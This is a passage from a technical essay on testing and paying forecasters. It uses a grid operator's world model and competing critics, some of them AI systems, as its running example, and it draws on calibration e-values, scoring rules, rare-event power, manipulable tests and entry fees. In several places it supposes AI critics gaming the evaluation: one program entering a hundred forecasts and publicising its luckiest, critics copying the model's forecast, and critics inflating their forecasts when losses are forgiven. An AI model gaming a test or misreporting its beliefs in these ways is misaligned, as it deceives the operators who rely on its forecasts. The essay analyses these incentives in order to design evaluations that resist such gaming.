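A test can also check the world model without a rival forecast. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests calibration alone, for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, such as one for tomorrow's temperature. If such forecasts are calibrated, the outcome falls in the lowest tenth of the predicted distribution a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other part. The method estimates from past outcomes how the forecasts tend to miss and bets that the pattern will continue. For next-day forecasts it needs no assumptions about the weather, but it doesn't show whether another forecaster would do better.

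They applied it to temperature, wind and rain forecasts for 22 German weather stations. For wind at Schwerin, the e-value passed ten million at the end of 2011 but had fallen almost to zero by the end of the data in March 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction, so the bets began to lose. Over the whole period the errors nearly cancelled, so the usual chart of forecast errors showed little sign of a problem. The earlier peak is still valid evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would have at most a one in ten million chance of ever reaching it.

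A grid model could go wrong in the same way, by understating the risk in winter and overstating it in summer. The operator should therefore record each test's highest value as well as its latest.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Multiplying the bets together assumes that each one settles before the critic places the next. Suppose instead that the critic makes a forecast every day for a plan that resolves three days later. Three plans are then always pending, and one storm could overload lines under all of them.

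Henzi and Ziegel's solution is to split the plans into three sequences, each containing every third plan. Within a sequence, each plan resolves before the next forecast is due, so the operator can multiply the bets in each sequence and average the three products. This wastes a lot of evidence. If ten overloads in 200 plans are spread evenly over the three sequences, each likelihood ratio is about 3, and so is their average, compared with 26 for a single product over all 200 plans. Something similar happened at Brussels, where one rain comparison had an e-value of about 130 for next-day forecasts but only 3.4 for forecasts five days ahead. The Diebold-Mariano test, which doesn't need to split the data, gave stronger evidence at five days than at one.

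Choe and Ramdas have to be more cautious when they test average superiority, and take the smallest of the products instead of the average.

An operator that stops early must also allow for the plans still pending. Henzi and Ziegel assume that all of them will go against the critic. In the grid example, this raises the threshold only from 20 to about 20.6, because the critic loses little capital on a day without an overload. When a single bet could wipe out most of the capital, the increase is very large. Arnold and colleagues instead multiply the threshold by e ln h for a delay of h periods, where e is about 2.718. For a three-day delay, this raises it from 20 to about 60. The operator needs none of these adjustments if each plan resolves before the critic forecasts the next.

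### Testing many critics at once

If 100 critics know nothing that the model doesn't, and the operator tests each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about five will appear to have refuted the model. The problem is worse with AI critics, because one program can enter a hundred different forecasts and publicize the one that happened to score best.

If the operator only wants to know whether the model is wrong, it can average the critics' likelihood ratios. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when the critics share data or copy one another, so the threshold of 20 still applies. With 100 critics, one ratio of 2,000 is enough to reach that threshold even if the other 99 critics have ratios of zero. A critic that correctly forecasts 5% can expect to raise the average to 20 by itself after about 467 plans, compared with 184 if it were judged alone. Each tenfold increase in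 the number of critics adds only about 141 plans, because the correct critic's ratio grows exponentially with the number of plans.

The same averaging helps a critic that thinks 2% is too low but doesn't know by how much. It can divide its £1 equally among bets on 3%, 5% and 8%. After ten overloads in 200 plans, its ratio is about 13.5, roughly half what it would have been if the critic had bet everything on 5%.

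When critics challenge different parts of the model, such as different regions of the grid, the operator also needs to know which critics to believe. Henzi and Ziegel point to a method by Wang and Ramdas that limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted. With 100 critics and a limit of 5%, the operator may accept k claims if each has an e-value of at least 2,000/k. A single accepted claim needs an e-value of at least 2,000, but ten accepted together need only 200 each. The operator must use each critic's current value, because the highest value a critic has reached is not an e-value.

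None of these corrections works if losing critics can be left out of the record. The operator has to count every critic that entered, including those that withdrew. If it can't, it should reset the chosen critic's ratio to 1 and test that critic only on new outcomes.

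## What if the harmful event is rare or never resolves?

The critic in the grid example can make its case within a few hundred plans because overloads are fairly common. Worse harms are usually much rarer. Suppose the world model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to a plan causing a regional blackout, and a critic assigns 0.0005. If the critic is right, it needs about 7,400 plans before it can expect evidence of 20 to 1 in its favour, by the same calculation that gave 184 plans for 5% against 2%. If the two forecasts are instead 0.000001 and 0.000005, it needs about 740,000 plans. At ten plans a day, an operator would take about two years to carry out 7,400 plans and about 200 years to carry out 740,000.

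The number of blackouts needed hardly changes. When both forecasts are small, the critic's is k times the model's p, and the critic is right, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows on average by about

p(k ln k − k + 1)

per plan. For k = 5, it reaches the logarithm of 20 by the time we would expect 3.7 blackouts, however rare they are. A critic that says ten times the model's figure needs about two blackouts, and one that says double needs about fifteen. If a blackout is a disaster, the operator may have to live through several of them to learn that its model was wrong.

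A critic that correctly puts the chance of a blackout at 0.0005 per plan has a 61% chance (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing none in a thousand plans, and so of losing money. At £10,000 per Brier point, it loses £2.40 over a thousand plans without a blackout and gains £8 from a single blackout. Its average profit is £1.60 per thousand plans, which would barely cover its electricity. The operator can raise the stakes, since the critic still does best by forecasting honestly when all payments are multiplied by the same amount. But to raise the average profit to £9 per plan, as in the original example, the operator would have to pay about £45,000 for a blackout and charge the critic £13.50 for every plan without one. A correct critic would then have a 61% chance of being £13,500 down after a thousand plans.

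Plans that pass without the harmful event are only weak evidence for the model. A thousand in a row bring the likelihood ratio to 0.67, or about 3 to 2 in the model's favour. It takes about 7,500 to reach 20 to 1.

### What ten thousand cells can show

Earthquake forecasters have worked with probabilities this small for years. They divide a region into cells and state the probability of at least one earthquake in each. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* examines how often a score would identify the better of two such forecasts when the true probability is 0.001 per cell. That is roughly the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. One forecaster states the true probability, and the other states a third of it. The evaluator calculates a 95% confidence interval for the expected score difference and declares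 a preference only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero.

With 10,000 cells, we expect ten earthquakes. The evaluator needs at least 13 to prefer the true forecast under the Brier score and at least 12 under the log score, which penalises the low forecast more heavily. It therefore picks the true forecast only 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the log score. With either score, it picks the false forecast about once in 2,000 trials and otherwise can't decide. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of cells.

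| Cells | Brier picks the true forecast | Log picks the true forecast | Gambling score picks the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 30% | 33% |
| 20,000 | 36% | 53% | 56% |

None of this requires any outcomes, so an operator can work out in advance whether a trial of a critic has a reasonable chance of producing a conclusive result.

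The last column concerns the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists introduced to compare forecasts of different kinds. Each forecaster stakes one unit per cell, divided between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to its forecast, and the forecasters share the pot in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. If p̄ is the average forecast, forecaster i gains pᵢ/p̄ − 1 when the event happens and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄) − 1 when it does not. With a true probability of t, its expected gain is

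(pᵢ − p̄)(t − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

A forecaster therefore profits when their forecast is on the same side of the average as the truth, and can profit more by forecasting further from the average than the truth is. Suppose the true risk of an overload is 2% and three forecasters say 1.5%, 2% and 3%. The average is 2.17%, and the forecaster who says 1.5% expects to gain four times as much as the one who correctly says 2%. This proves that the score is improper for three forecasters, and the same argument works for any larger number.

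With two forecasters, the expected gain of the first becomes

[(p₂ − t)² − (p₁ − t)²] / (4p̄(1 − p̄)),

so the forecast closer to the truth wins. But the denominator contains the forecasts themselves. If the operator paid a lone critic this way, a critic that believed 5% would earn most against the model's 2% by stating about 4.3%. Ranking several forecasters by their gains against a common reference goes wrong for the same reason. In the table, the reference forecast is 0.005, which is five times too high, and collecting more data only makes the evaluator more likely to choose the false forecast. Sharing a pot may look like a natural way to pay critics, but the plain score difference is safer.

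### Judging critics only after a disaster

Quiet days provide little evidence about which forecast is better, but if an operator scored critics only on days with an overload, their best strategy would be to forecast a 100% chance of an overload every day. On a day with an overload, a critic that said 5% beats the model's 2% by 0.0579 Brier points, and one that said 100% beats it by 0.9604.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this happens with forecasts of quantities too. In its simulations, each outcome is a signal plus a larger amount of noise, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal, the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, and the "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average log scores over 10,000 outcomes,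 with the published signs reversed so that higher is better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% only | Weighted score, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.22 | −2.30 | −0.164 |
| Unconditional | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.204 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 | −2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. This reversal happens only when outcomes are hard to predict. When the signal is strong enough, the perfect forecaster is also the best on the highest outcomes.

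Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall record on growth did worse than the simplest model in the quarters of weakest growth. When they looked only at quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

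People also judge human forecasters this way. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter, although the supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

An operator can make a milder version of this mistake without noticing. Suppose it investigates every overload but checks and scores only a random tenth of the quiet days. Lerch and colleagues give a general formula for the forecast that such uneven weighting rewards. For a yes-or-no event, if a quiet day has weight w and an overload has weight 1, a critic that believes b does best by stating

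b / (b + w(1 − b)).

With b = 5% and w = 0.1, that is 34%. Multiplying the payments for the scored quiet days by ten removes the distortion. The operator may also use the forecasts to choose which plans to examine, for example every plan the critic rated above 4%, because that choice doesn't depend on what happened.

### Weighted scores and checks on the tail

Some scoring rules emphasise extreme outcomes and remain proper. The last column of the table above uses one of these, the censored likelihood score, and the extremist again comes last. If an outcome exceeds a threshold, the forecaster receives the usual log score for it. Otherwise, the forecaster receives the log of the probability it gave to the outcome staying below the threshold, so false alarms still lower its score.

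The censored score adds something only when the operator records sizes, such as the peak load on each line. For a yes-or-no event, it is just the ordinary log score, because "below the threshold" is a single outcome. Even when sizes are recorded, weighting doesn't create evidence. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions compares the likelihood of all the data, which is what the unweighted log score does.

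Weighting can also favour the worse forecast. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 observations from a distribution with frequent extremes and compared two imperfect forecasts. As they raised the threshold, tests based on two weighted scores increasingly favoured the worse one, which gave extremes too little probability. When no observations exceed the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, and forecasters who put less there score better. An operator using such a score on a short record would reward whoever understated the danger most.

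*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that proper scoring rules can't identify a forecast with the wrong tail, the part of the distribution that covers extreme outcomes. A forecast with a badly wrong tail may have almost the same expected score as one with the right tail. Allen and colleagues prove that combining several scoring rules doesn't solve this, and propose two direct checks instead.

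The first check compares how often extreme loads occur with how often the world model predicted them. Suppose that for each plan the model gives a probability that some line will exceed 110% of its limit, and these probabilities add up to 4 over a year. If ten plans lead to such a load, the occurrence ratio is 10/4, or 2.5, so the model probably understates the risk. The second check tests severity by finding where each load above 110% falls in the distribution the model gave for such loads. About a tenth of the loads should fall in each tenth of that distribution. A model needs to pass both checks, because it can predict the right number of extreme loads and still be wrong about how extreme they are.

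This check is useful for rare harms because it can use near misses. The operator can calculate the ratio at 90%, 100% and 110% of the limit and see whether it drifts away from 1. Extreme value theory gives some support for extending the pattern to higher loads. For many common distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. But the extension would fail if something new happened at very high loads, such as protective equipment disconnecting a line. The threshold also has to be high enough to represent the tail and low enough to leave some data. Allen and colleagues used a million simulated outcomes to illustrate the checks for three forecasters, and few operators will have that many.

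These checks are better for diagnosing problems with forecasts than for setting payments, because a forecaster can pass both by issuing the same long-run distribution every day. Ordinary calibration tests have the same weakness.

### Pooling similar events

The most direct remedy is to combine many short records. Two hundred grid operators that use the same world model and each carry out ten plans a day would together reach the 740,000 plans in about a year. The earthquake comparison also combines records, using thousands of cells in place of thousands of years at one location.

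Forecasts should be pooled only across cases that are alike in the respect under dispute. If the critic is right about coastal grids and wrong about inland ones, the pooled score shows only whether its errors outweigh its successes. The operators should therefore define the groups before they see any outcomes, even though smaller groups take longer to evaluate.

A worse problem is that rare harms tend to occur in clusters. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* points out that earthquakes cluster in space and time, so treating forecast cells as independent is wrong. If a critic's probability for a blackout is five times the model's, each blackout multiplies the likelihood ratio by about five. If one storm causes five blackouts on neighbouring grids, treating them as independent multiplies the ratio by more than 3,000. One bad storm may then look like overwhelming evidence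 for the critic. It would be safer to ask for forecasts of a single combined event, such as "at least one blackout in the region today", so that the storm counts only once.

### Scoring the steps that lead to a disaster

A blackout usually comes at the end of a chain of events, and the earlier events are more common. The critic and the world model can forecast each event separately, as in this invented example. The last column shows how many plans it takes before a correct critic can expect evidence of 20 to 1 in its favor.

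| Event | World model | Critic | Plans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line overloads | 2% | 5% | 184 |
| A line disconnects, given an overload | 1% | 2% | about 15,300 |
| A blackout follows, given a disconnection | 0.5% | 0.5% | no dispute |
| The plan causes a blackout | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | about 740,000 |

Scoring the first two links settles the dispute nearly fifty times as fast as waiting for blackouts, because the critic disagrees with the model about links that the operator can observe often. If the critic instead accepted the model's figures for the first two links but put the last one at 2.5%, settling the dispute would take about 147 disconnections. With one disconnection in every 5,000 plans, that would take about 730,000 plans, so splitting the chain would save almost no time.

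In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose the same approach for threats to humanity as a whole, where nobody can score the forecasts after the fact. They want forecasters to build trees of earlier events that resolve within a few years, and they measure how informative each event is. The measure is the size of the gap between forecasters' average probability of catastrophe if the early event happens and their average if it doesn't, divided by how much forecasters disagree within each case. An AI system reaching a high score on a software engineering test might rate well, while the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series would rate close to zero. However, the measure reflects what forecasters believe about the connection between the early event and the catastrophe, and they could all be wrong about it.

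Karger and colleagues also discuss whether a score should penalize underestimates of catastrophe more than overestimates, since underestimates could be much worse. They argue against this because it would encourage forecasters to exaggerate, and people would then stop trusting the forecasts. They think policymakers should account for the difference in their decisions instead. For the grid operator, that means reducing the maximum risk it accepts and leaving the critic's payment unchanged.

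### Does a good short-run record help?

An operator might trust the critics with the best record on common events to forecast rare ones. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some evidence on whether this works. It collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about catastrophes as late as 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions that had resolved by then with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

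This shows that picking the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions, since nobody yet knows who was right about those. The test was also weak, because it had few questions and the groups of participants differed little in accuracy.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the number of unlikely events that didn't happen. A critic that dismisses every rare harm can build an impressive record in the same way. But predicting no change fails when something unusual happens. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

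### Paying critics to predict one another

For questions that will not resolve in time, Karger and colleagues suggest reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays forecasters more the closer their answers are to the other team's median. The results are available within days, even for a question about the next century. They report earlier research in which forecasts made this way were often as accurate as forecasts of the events themselves, though that comparison could only use questions with known answers.

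Forecasters can agree without being right. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and win a prize if their answers match. They might all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious work and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. To rule out the lazy outcomes, the organiser has to convince everyone that at least one of them will do the work honestly, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer.

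Both conditions look doubtful for AI critics. Two copies of one program can reach the same wrong answer without communicating. If the critics can see the world model's forecast, repeating it is also the easiest way to match each other, so the operator would be paying them to endorse the model.

In Karger and colleagues' formal model, a forecaster who cares both about the truth and about matching the others reports a weighted average of its own belief and the answer it expects from them. If it gives the two equal weight, believes 5% and expects the others to say 2%, it reports 3.5%. A critic trained only on matching would report 2%. Someone with private information has the same reason to suppress it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, since if each member has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of fifty will miss it only 0.5% of the time. This is reasonable when the fact is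 in an article in an obscure language. It helps much less if the critics share the same training and blind spots, and a critic is most valuable when it has noticed something the others have missed. Karger and colleagues also warn that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception.

### When someone heeds the warning

Scoring against outcomes also assumes that the plan goes ahead. If the operator believes the critic's 5% and blocks the plan, nobody will see whether it would have caused an overload. Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds 50%. If distancing always works and infections always surge without it,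 a forecast above 50% leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast probability can be correct.

The solution is to forecast the outcome of each action separately, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts can be correct whatever the government decides. The grid critic should likewise forecast the probability of an overload if the operator carries out the plan. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this works only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If the operator reads the 5% forecast, goes ahead anyway and sends extra engineers, the warning has changed the risk. The forecast then has to specify the precautions too, or the operator has to leave the forecast sealed until the event resolves.

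Even conditional forecasts can't be scored when the plan is blocked. Suppose the operator blocks any plan that the critic puts above 3% and pays the score difference on the rest. A critic that believes the risk is 5% and says so earns nothing. If it says 3%, the plan goes ahead and the critic expects to gain 0.0005 Brier points, or £5. The payment therefore rewards it for understating the danger. If the operator instead pays a fee for each blocked plan, a critic can collect it by objecting to everything, since blocked plans have no outcomes to check its forecasts against.

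As described earlier, the operator can avoid this by basing the decision on the world model's forecast alone, or by carrying out a random share of the plans it would normally block and increasing the payments to match. Under the first option, the operator ignores the critic's warning, at least for that plan. The second is tolerable for overloads, which are expensive but rarely kill anyone. For a blackout risk of five in a million, an operator that carried out 1% of the plans it would normally block would need 74 million such plans to obtain 740,000 outcomes. No operator should carry out blocked plans at random when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

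Boeken and colleagues also consider paying the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If the operator always takes the best action according to the forecasts, a critic paid this way has an incentive to help the operator choose well but, as with a payment based on a single cutoff, no incentive to be precise. Adding a small, strictly proper score makes the critic honest about the action the operator takes, provided the best action is known to be better than the others by some minimum amount. Forecasts for rejected actions remain untested, and they show that no scoring rule can make honesty about a rejected action the critic's only optimal choice when the operator always follows the forecasts.

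It therefore seems best to let some disputed plans go ahead when the operator could survive the harm, and to score the forecasts against what happens. If the operator couldn't survive it, a critic's warning should prompt engineers to inspect the model's assumptions. The operator can then pay the critic for any specific flaw the engineers confirm, without waiting for an outcome.

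## Can a critic that knows nothing still get paid?

An uninformed critic knows nothing about the plans beyond the world model's forecasts. Such a critic can pass almost any test of its own forecasts on their own. It can't expect to profit from the score difference if the world model is right and the operator makes the critic pay its losses. But if the operator forgives the losses, the critic can expect to earn about £192 per plan by giving every plan a 100% chance of overload.

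### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

An operator would keep out very few critics by requiring them to show, before they enter, that their forecasts are well calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge can produce calibrated forecasts whatever happens. Pomatto explains in *Testable forecasts* (2021) that their algorithm relies on choosing forecasts at random.

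A forecaster that follows a fixed rule can fail badly. An adversary who knows the rule could cause an overload whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent one otherwise. All the forecasts below 50% would then be too low, and the rest would be too high.

One simple random procedure uses only whole percentages. For each percentage r, the forecaster keeps a running total of its errors, y − r, on the plans that received that forecast. A positive total means overloads have happened too often. The total for 0% can never be negative and the total for 100% can never be positive. So either some percentage has a total of exactly zero, and the forecaster uses that one, or there are two neighbouring percentages, r and r′, where the lower has a positive total A and the higher a negative total −B. The forecaster then picks r with probability B/(A + B) and r′ otherwise. The expected change in the sum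 of the squared totals is

2AB/(A + B) × [(y − r) − (y − r′)],

plus a term that is never more than 1. The outcome y cancels, which leaves only the gap of one percentage point between r′ and r. An adversary therefore can't make the totals grow quickly unless it knows the random choice in advance. After many plans, each total is a small fraction of the number of plans, and finer steps make that fraction smaller.

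### Passing other tests

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove a much more general result. If a test rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are, then a forecaster who knows nothing can avoid rejection for any number of periods it chooses.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, which chooses a theory of how the outcomes arise, and nature, which chooses the true process. If the forecaster knew nature's choice, it could report the truth and pass with a probability of, say, 95%. The minimax theorem implies that a player who may randomise does almost as well moving first as moving second. A single random mixture of theories must therefore pass with a probability close to 95% whatever nature chooses. The proof shows that this mixture exists, but computing it may be hard.

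Some tests resist this strategy. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that they have to use predictions that depend on data nobody has observed yet. A critic that states one probability per plan doesn't supply such predictions. Another approach is to restrict the theories a forecaster may submit. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which the expert has to name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. An informed expert passes, and an uninformed one can't manipulate the test. A grid critic could name the month by which it will be able to predict the following year's overload rate to within half a percentage point.

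A carelessly designed test against the world model can also pay a critic that knows nothing. Suppose the operator pays a fixed prize to any critic whose forecasts gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than the model did. Pomatto gives a strategy that beats such a test. Ten plans with two possible outcomes each have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. The critic picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and slightly raises the model's probabilities for all the others so that they add up to one. It loses only if the sequence it picked occurs, so it has at least a 99.9% chance of winning whatever the true risks are.

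But the critic's advantage is usually tiny. If it rules out a sequence with five overloads, which the model gives a probability of about three in a billion, its likelihood ratio is only 1.000000003. Requiring a ratio of 20 defeats the strategy because, if the model is right, no critic has more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if it randomises.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because a test against the model can reject a critic that knows the truth. If the model correctly forecasts a 2% risk, a critic that also forecasts 2% never outscores it. The operator can accept this because it doesn't need to pay for a forecast it already has. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) finds something similar for a test against the tester's own beliefs, which rejects informed experts in cases where the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities anyway.

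### Why randomising loses money

Under the score difference, a critic can't gain by randomising. Let d = q − p be the critic's departure from the model's forecast, and let t be the true risk. The critic's average Brier payment is

2E[d(t − p)] − E[d²].

The first term is positive only if the critic tends to move the forecast in the direction that would correct the model's errors. If the critic raises and lowers the forecast at random, with an average change of zero, that term is zero and the critic loses d² on average, however wrong the model is. The table shows the average payment per plan for three uninformed critics, at £10,000 per point, when the model's forecast is 2%.

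| True risk | Copies the model | Always says 5% | Says 0% or 4% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £0 | −£9 | −£4 |
| 3% | £0 | −£3 | −£4 |
| 5% | £0 | +£9 | −£4 |

Only the critic that copies the world model's forecasts is sure to avoid a loss, and it never earns anything. The critic that always says 5% does get paid if the true risk happens to be 5%. The payment rewards a better forecast, so when every plan carries the same risk, one lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. A critic that has to give separate figures for fifty kinds of plan is much less likely to profit from luck, because it would have to guess the direction of many different errors in the model's forecasts.

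### What a second forecaster changes

The impossibility results are about one forecaster judged alone. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify it in a fixed time and with any desired reliability. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) states that a likelihood-ratio test identifies the informed forecaster unless the uninformed one made forecasts close to the informed one's.

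The grid example shows why the qualification is needed. If the true risk is 5%, the evidence against a forecast of 2% reaches 20 to 1 after about 184 plans on average. If the true risk is 2.1%, it takes about 119,000 plans, but 2% and 2.1% are so close that it hardly matters which forecaster the operator listens to.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why an informed rival matters so much. On the mixed grid described earlier, anyone who can't tell the 11% plans from the 1% plans would put every plan's risk at 2%, and nobody can fault a lone forecaster who does so. A rival who can tell the plans apart exposes that forecaster's ignorance by forecasting more accurately.

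Kavaler and Smorodinsky ask which test an operator should use to compare two forecasters. They set three conditions. The test must treat both forecasters alike. If one forecaster knows the truth, the test must never choose the other, though it may remain undecided. If something happens that one forecaster considered possible and the other had ruled out, the test must have some chance of favouring the first. Essentially only one test meets all three conditions, and it is based on the long-run likelihood ratio. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can choose the wrong forecaster, and a ranking based on cross-calibration fails the third condition.

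That test gives a result only after infinitely many outcomes. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, offer a version that operators can use at any time. It converts a likelihood ratio L into a ranking of L/(1 + L) for one forecaster and 1/(1 + L) for the other. Ten overloads in 200 plans gave a ratio of 26, so the critic's ranking is about 0.96 and the world model's is about 0.04.

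A ranking of 0.96 doesn't mean the critic is probably right. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, a fair coin determines whether it rains. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain, and the other always gives 10%. The test will eventually favour the first, although both are wrong.

All these guarantees of finding an expert assume that at least one of the forecasters is an expert. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) reports a result from *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) that two uninformed experts can independently pass a comparative test even if the tester has infinitely many outcomes. This is a serious limitation for safety models, because it might be that neither the critic nor the world model knows the true risks. The operator can still learn which of the two has forecast better, but it shouldn't treat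 the winner as an expert.

Comparison is harder still if the critic only recommends blocking or allowing a plan. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) studies a decision maker and an adviser, such as a government and its opposition, when nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. One of them knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about being judged the better informed. The test scores each decision and averages the scores. Some test of this kind identifies the better-informed one if both choose at the same time, but none does in general if one responds to the other. When one option is safe and the other risky, as with blocking or allowing a plan, a test can identify the better-informed one if the adviser speaks first, but not if the decision maker does.

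But the test distorts the decisions. With two options, no such test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random already achieves half. A world model that follows a fixed rule wouldn't distort its decisions to win, but Babichenko finds that if both parties choose what they think best, no one can tell from the record whether following the adviser would have been better. It therefore seems wiser to ask critics for probabilities and score them on plans that go ahead.

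### Critics that wrongly think they know something

An uninformed critic may sincerely disagree with the model. Under the Brier score, such a critic loses exactly as much as it expected to gain if the model turns out to be right. For example, if the model's forecast is 2%, a critic that puts the probability at 5% expects to earn £9 per plan, but loses £9 per plan if the model is right. A critic that puts it at 22% expects to earn £400 per plan, so when the model is right, the most mistaken critics are the keenest to enter.

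An entry fee doesn't change what a critic should report, since the critic pays the same fee whatever it reports. But it deters critics with small disagreements, whether or not they are right. With a fee of £5 per plan, a critic that correctly believes the probability is 4% stays out because it expects only £4, while one that wrongly believes it is 10% expects £64 and joins. The fee is more useful against developers who enter a hundred versions of one program and hope that one will build up an impressive record.

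Barreras and Riascos cite an earlier proof that no contract attracts only informed experts when a tester faces a single expert. The grid example shows a simple form of the problem. A critic that knows the risk is 5% and one that merely believes it do the same calculation and expect the same payment, so any terms that attract the first also attract the second.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that a tester can identify worthless theories if informed experts can acquire more information. In their model, the tester hires someone who may be an expert to produce a theory, and pays them according to how well it performs. Suppose a real expert can run a pilot study before committing to a theory, which cuts the chance of the data contradicting it from 50% to 40%. If the tester pays £45 for the theory and charges a £100 penalty when the data contradict it, an expert who can run the study expects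 to gain £5, while anyone else expects to lose £5 and should decline.

The right terms depend on what the critics believe at the start. Suppose the grid critic must pay an entry fee, and that two possible critics both start by putting a plan's risk at 2%, but one can study each plan to learn whether its risk is 11% or 1%. The one that can study expects £9 per plan and the other nothing, so a fee of £5 separates them. If both instead start at 5%, and a study would reveal a risk of either 14% or 4%, the one that can study expects £18 and the other £9. Keeping the second critic out then takes a fee of at least £9, but any fee above £9 would also keep out the critic that started at 2% and can study. If critics are already certain of the outcome, a study adds nothing, so no fee can separate those that can study from those that can't.

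Barreras and Riascos get a stronger result by assuming that uninformed experts are extremely cautious. Two experts forecast without seeing each other's numbers, and each receives the Brier score difference plus a small bonus. An informed expert can always expect at least the bonus. Suppose an uninformed expert thinks any risk from 2% to 10% is possible. The safest forecast is 6%, but if the true risk is 2% or 10% and the rival knows it, this forecast loses £16 on average. A £10 bonus doesn't cover that loss, so an expert who accepts only contracts that are profitable in the worst case will decline.

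Few people or AI systems are likely to be that cautious. The bonus would also be a mistake if critics can see the world model's forecast, because a critic could copy it and collect £10 on every plan. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge a similar weakness, which is that uninformed experts always get paid if they make identical forecasts.

It may be more practical to let uninformed critics in and limit the damage they do. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski propose contracts in which the expert chooses a grace period during which the decision maker can't dismiss it. After that, the decision maker dismisses the expert as soon as the average benefit of following its forecasts, minus what the expert has been paid, falls below the benefit of ignoring them. A decision maker patient enough to care only about long-run averages does almost as well as it could with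 an honest expert, and loses almost nothing to an uninformed one.

The grid operator's alternative to following the critic is to use the world model's own forecast. The operator could let a critic influence decisions about minor overloads for a trial period and stop once the results were worse than the model's. A trial wouldn't be safe for decisions about blackouts, because following the critic could cause unacceptable damage before the operator dismissed it. Olszewski and Peski also find that if the decision maker cares even slightly more about early results than later ones, the scheme may need to let the decision maker rehire a dismissed expert.

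### What happens if the operator forgives losses

The protections described so far all depend on uninformed critics losing money. An operator might waive negative payments, perhaps to attract small research groups that can't afford losses. A critic would then receive the score difference when it is positive and nothing when it is negative.

Suppose a critic's estimate of the risk is 2%, the same as the model's. If it reports 100%, it receives 0.9604 points if an overload happens and pays nothing if one doesn't. Its expected payment is 0.02 × 0.9604 = 0.0192 points, or £192 per plan. Over a thousand plans, the operator would pay about £192,000 for no information. Informed critics would have the same incentive to report 100%. A critic that believes the risk is 5% would expect £29 from reporting 5% and £480 from reporting 100%. Both critics would therefore report 100%, and the operator couldn't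 tell them apart.

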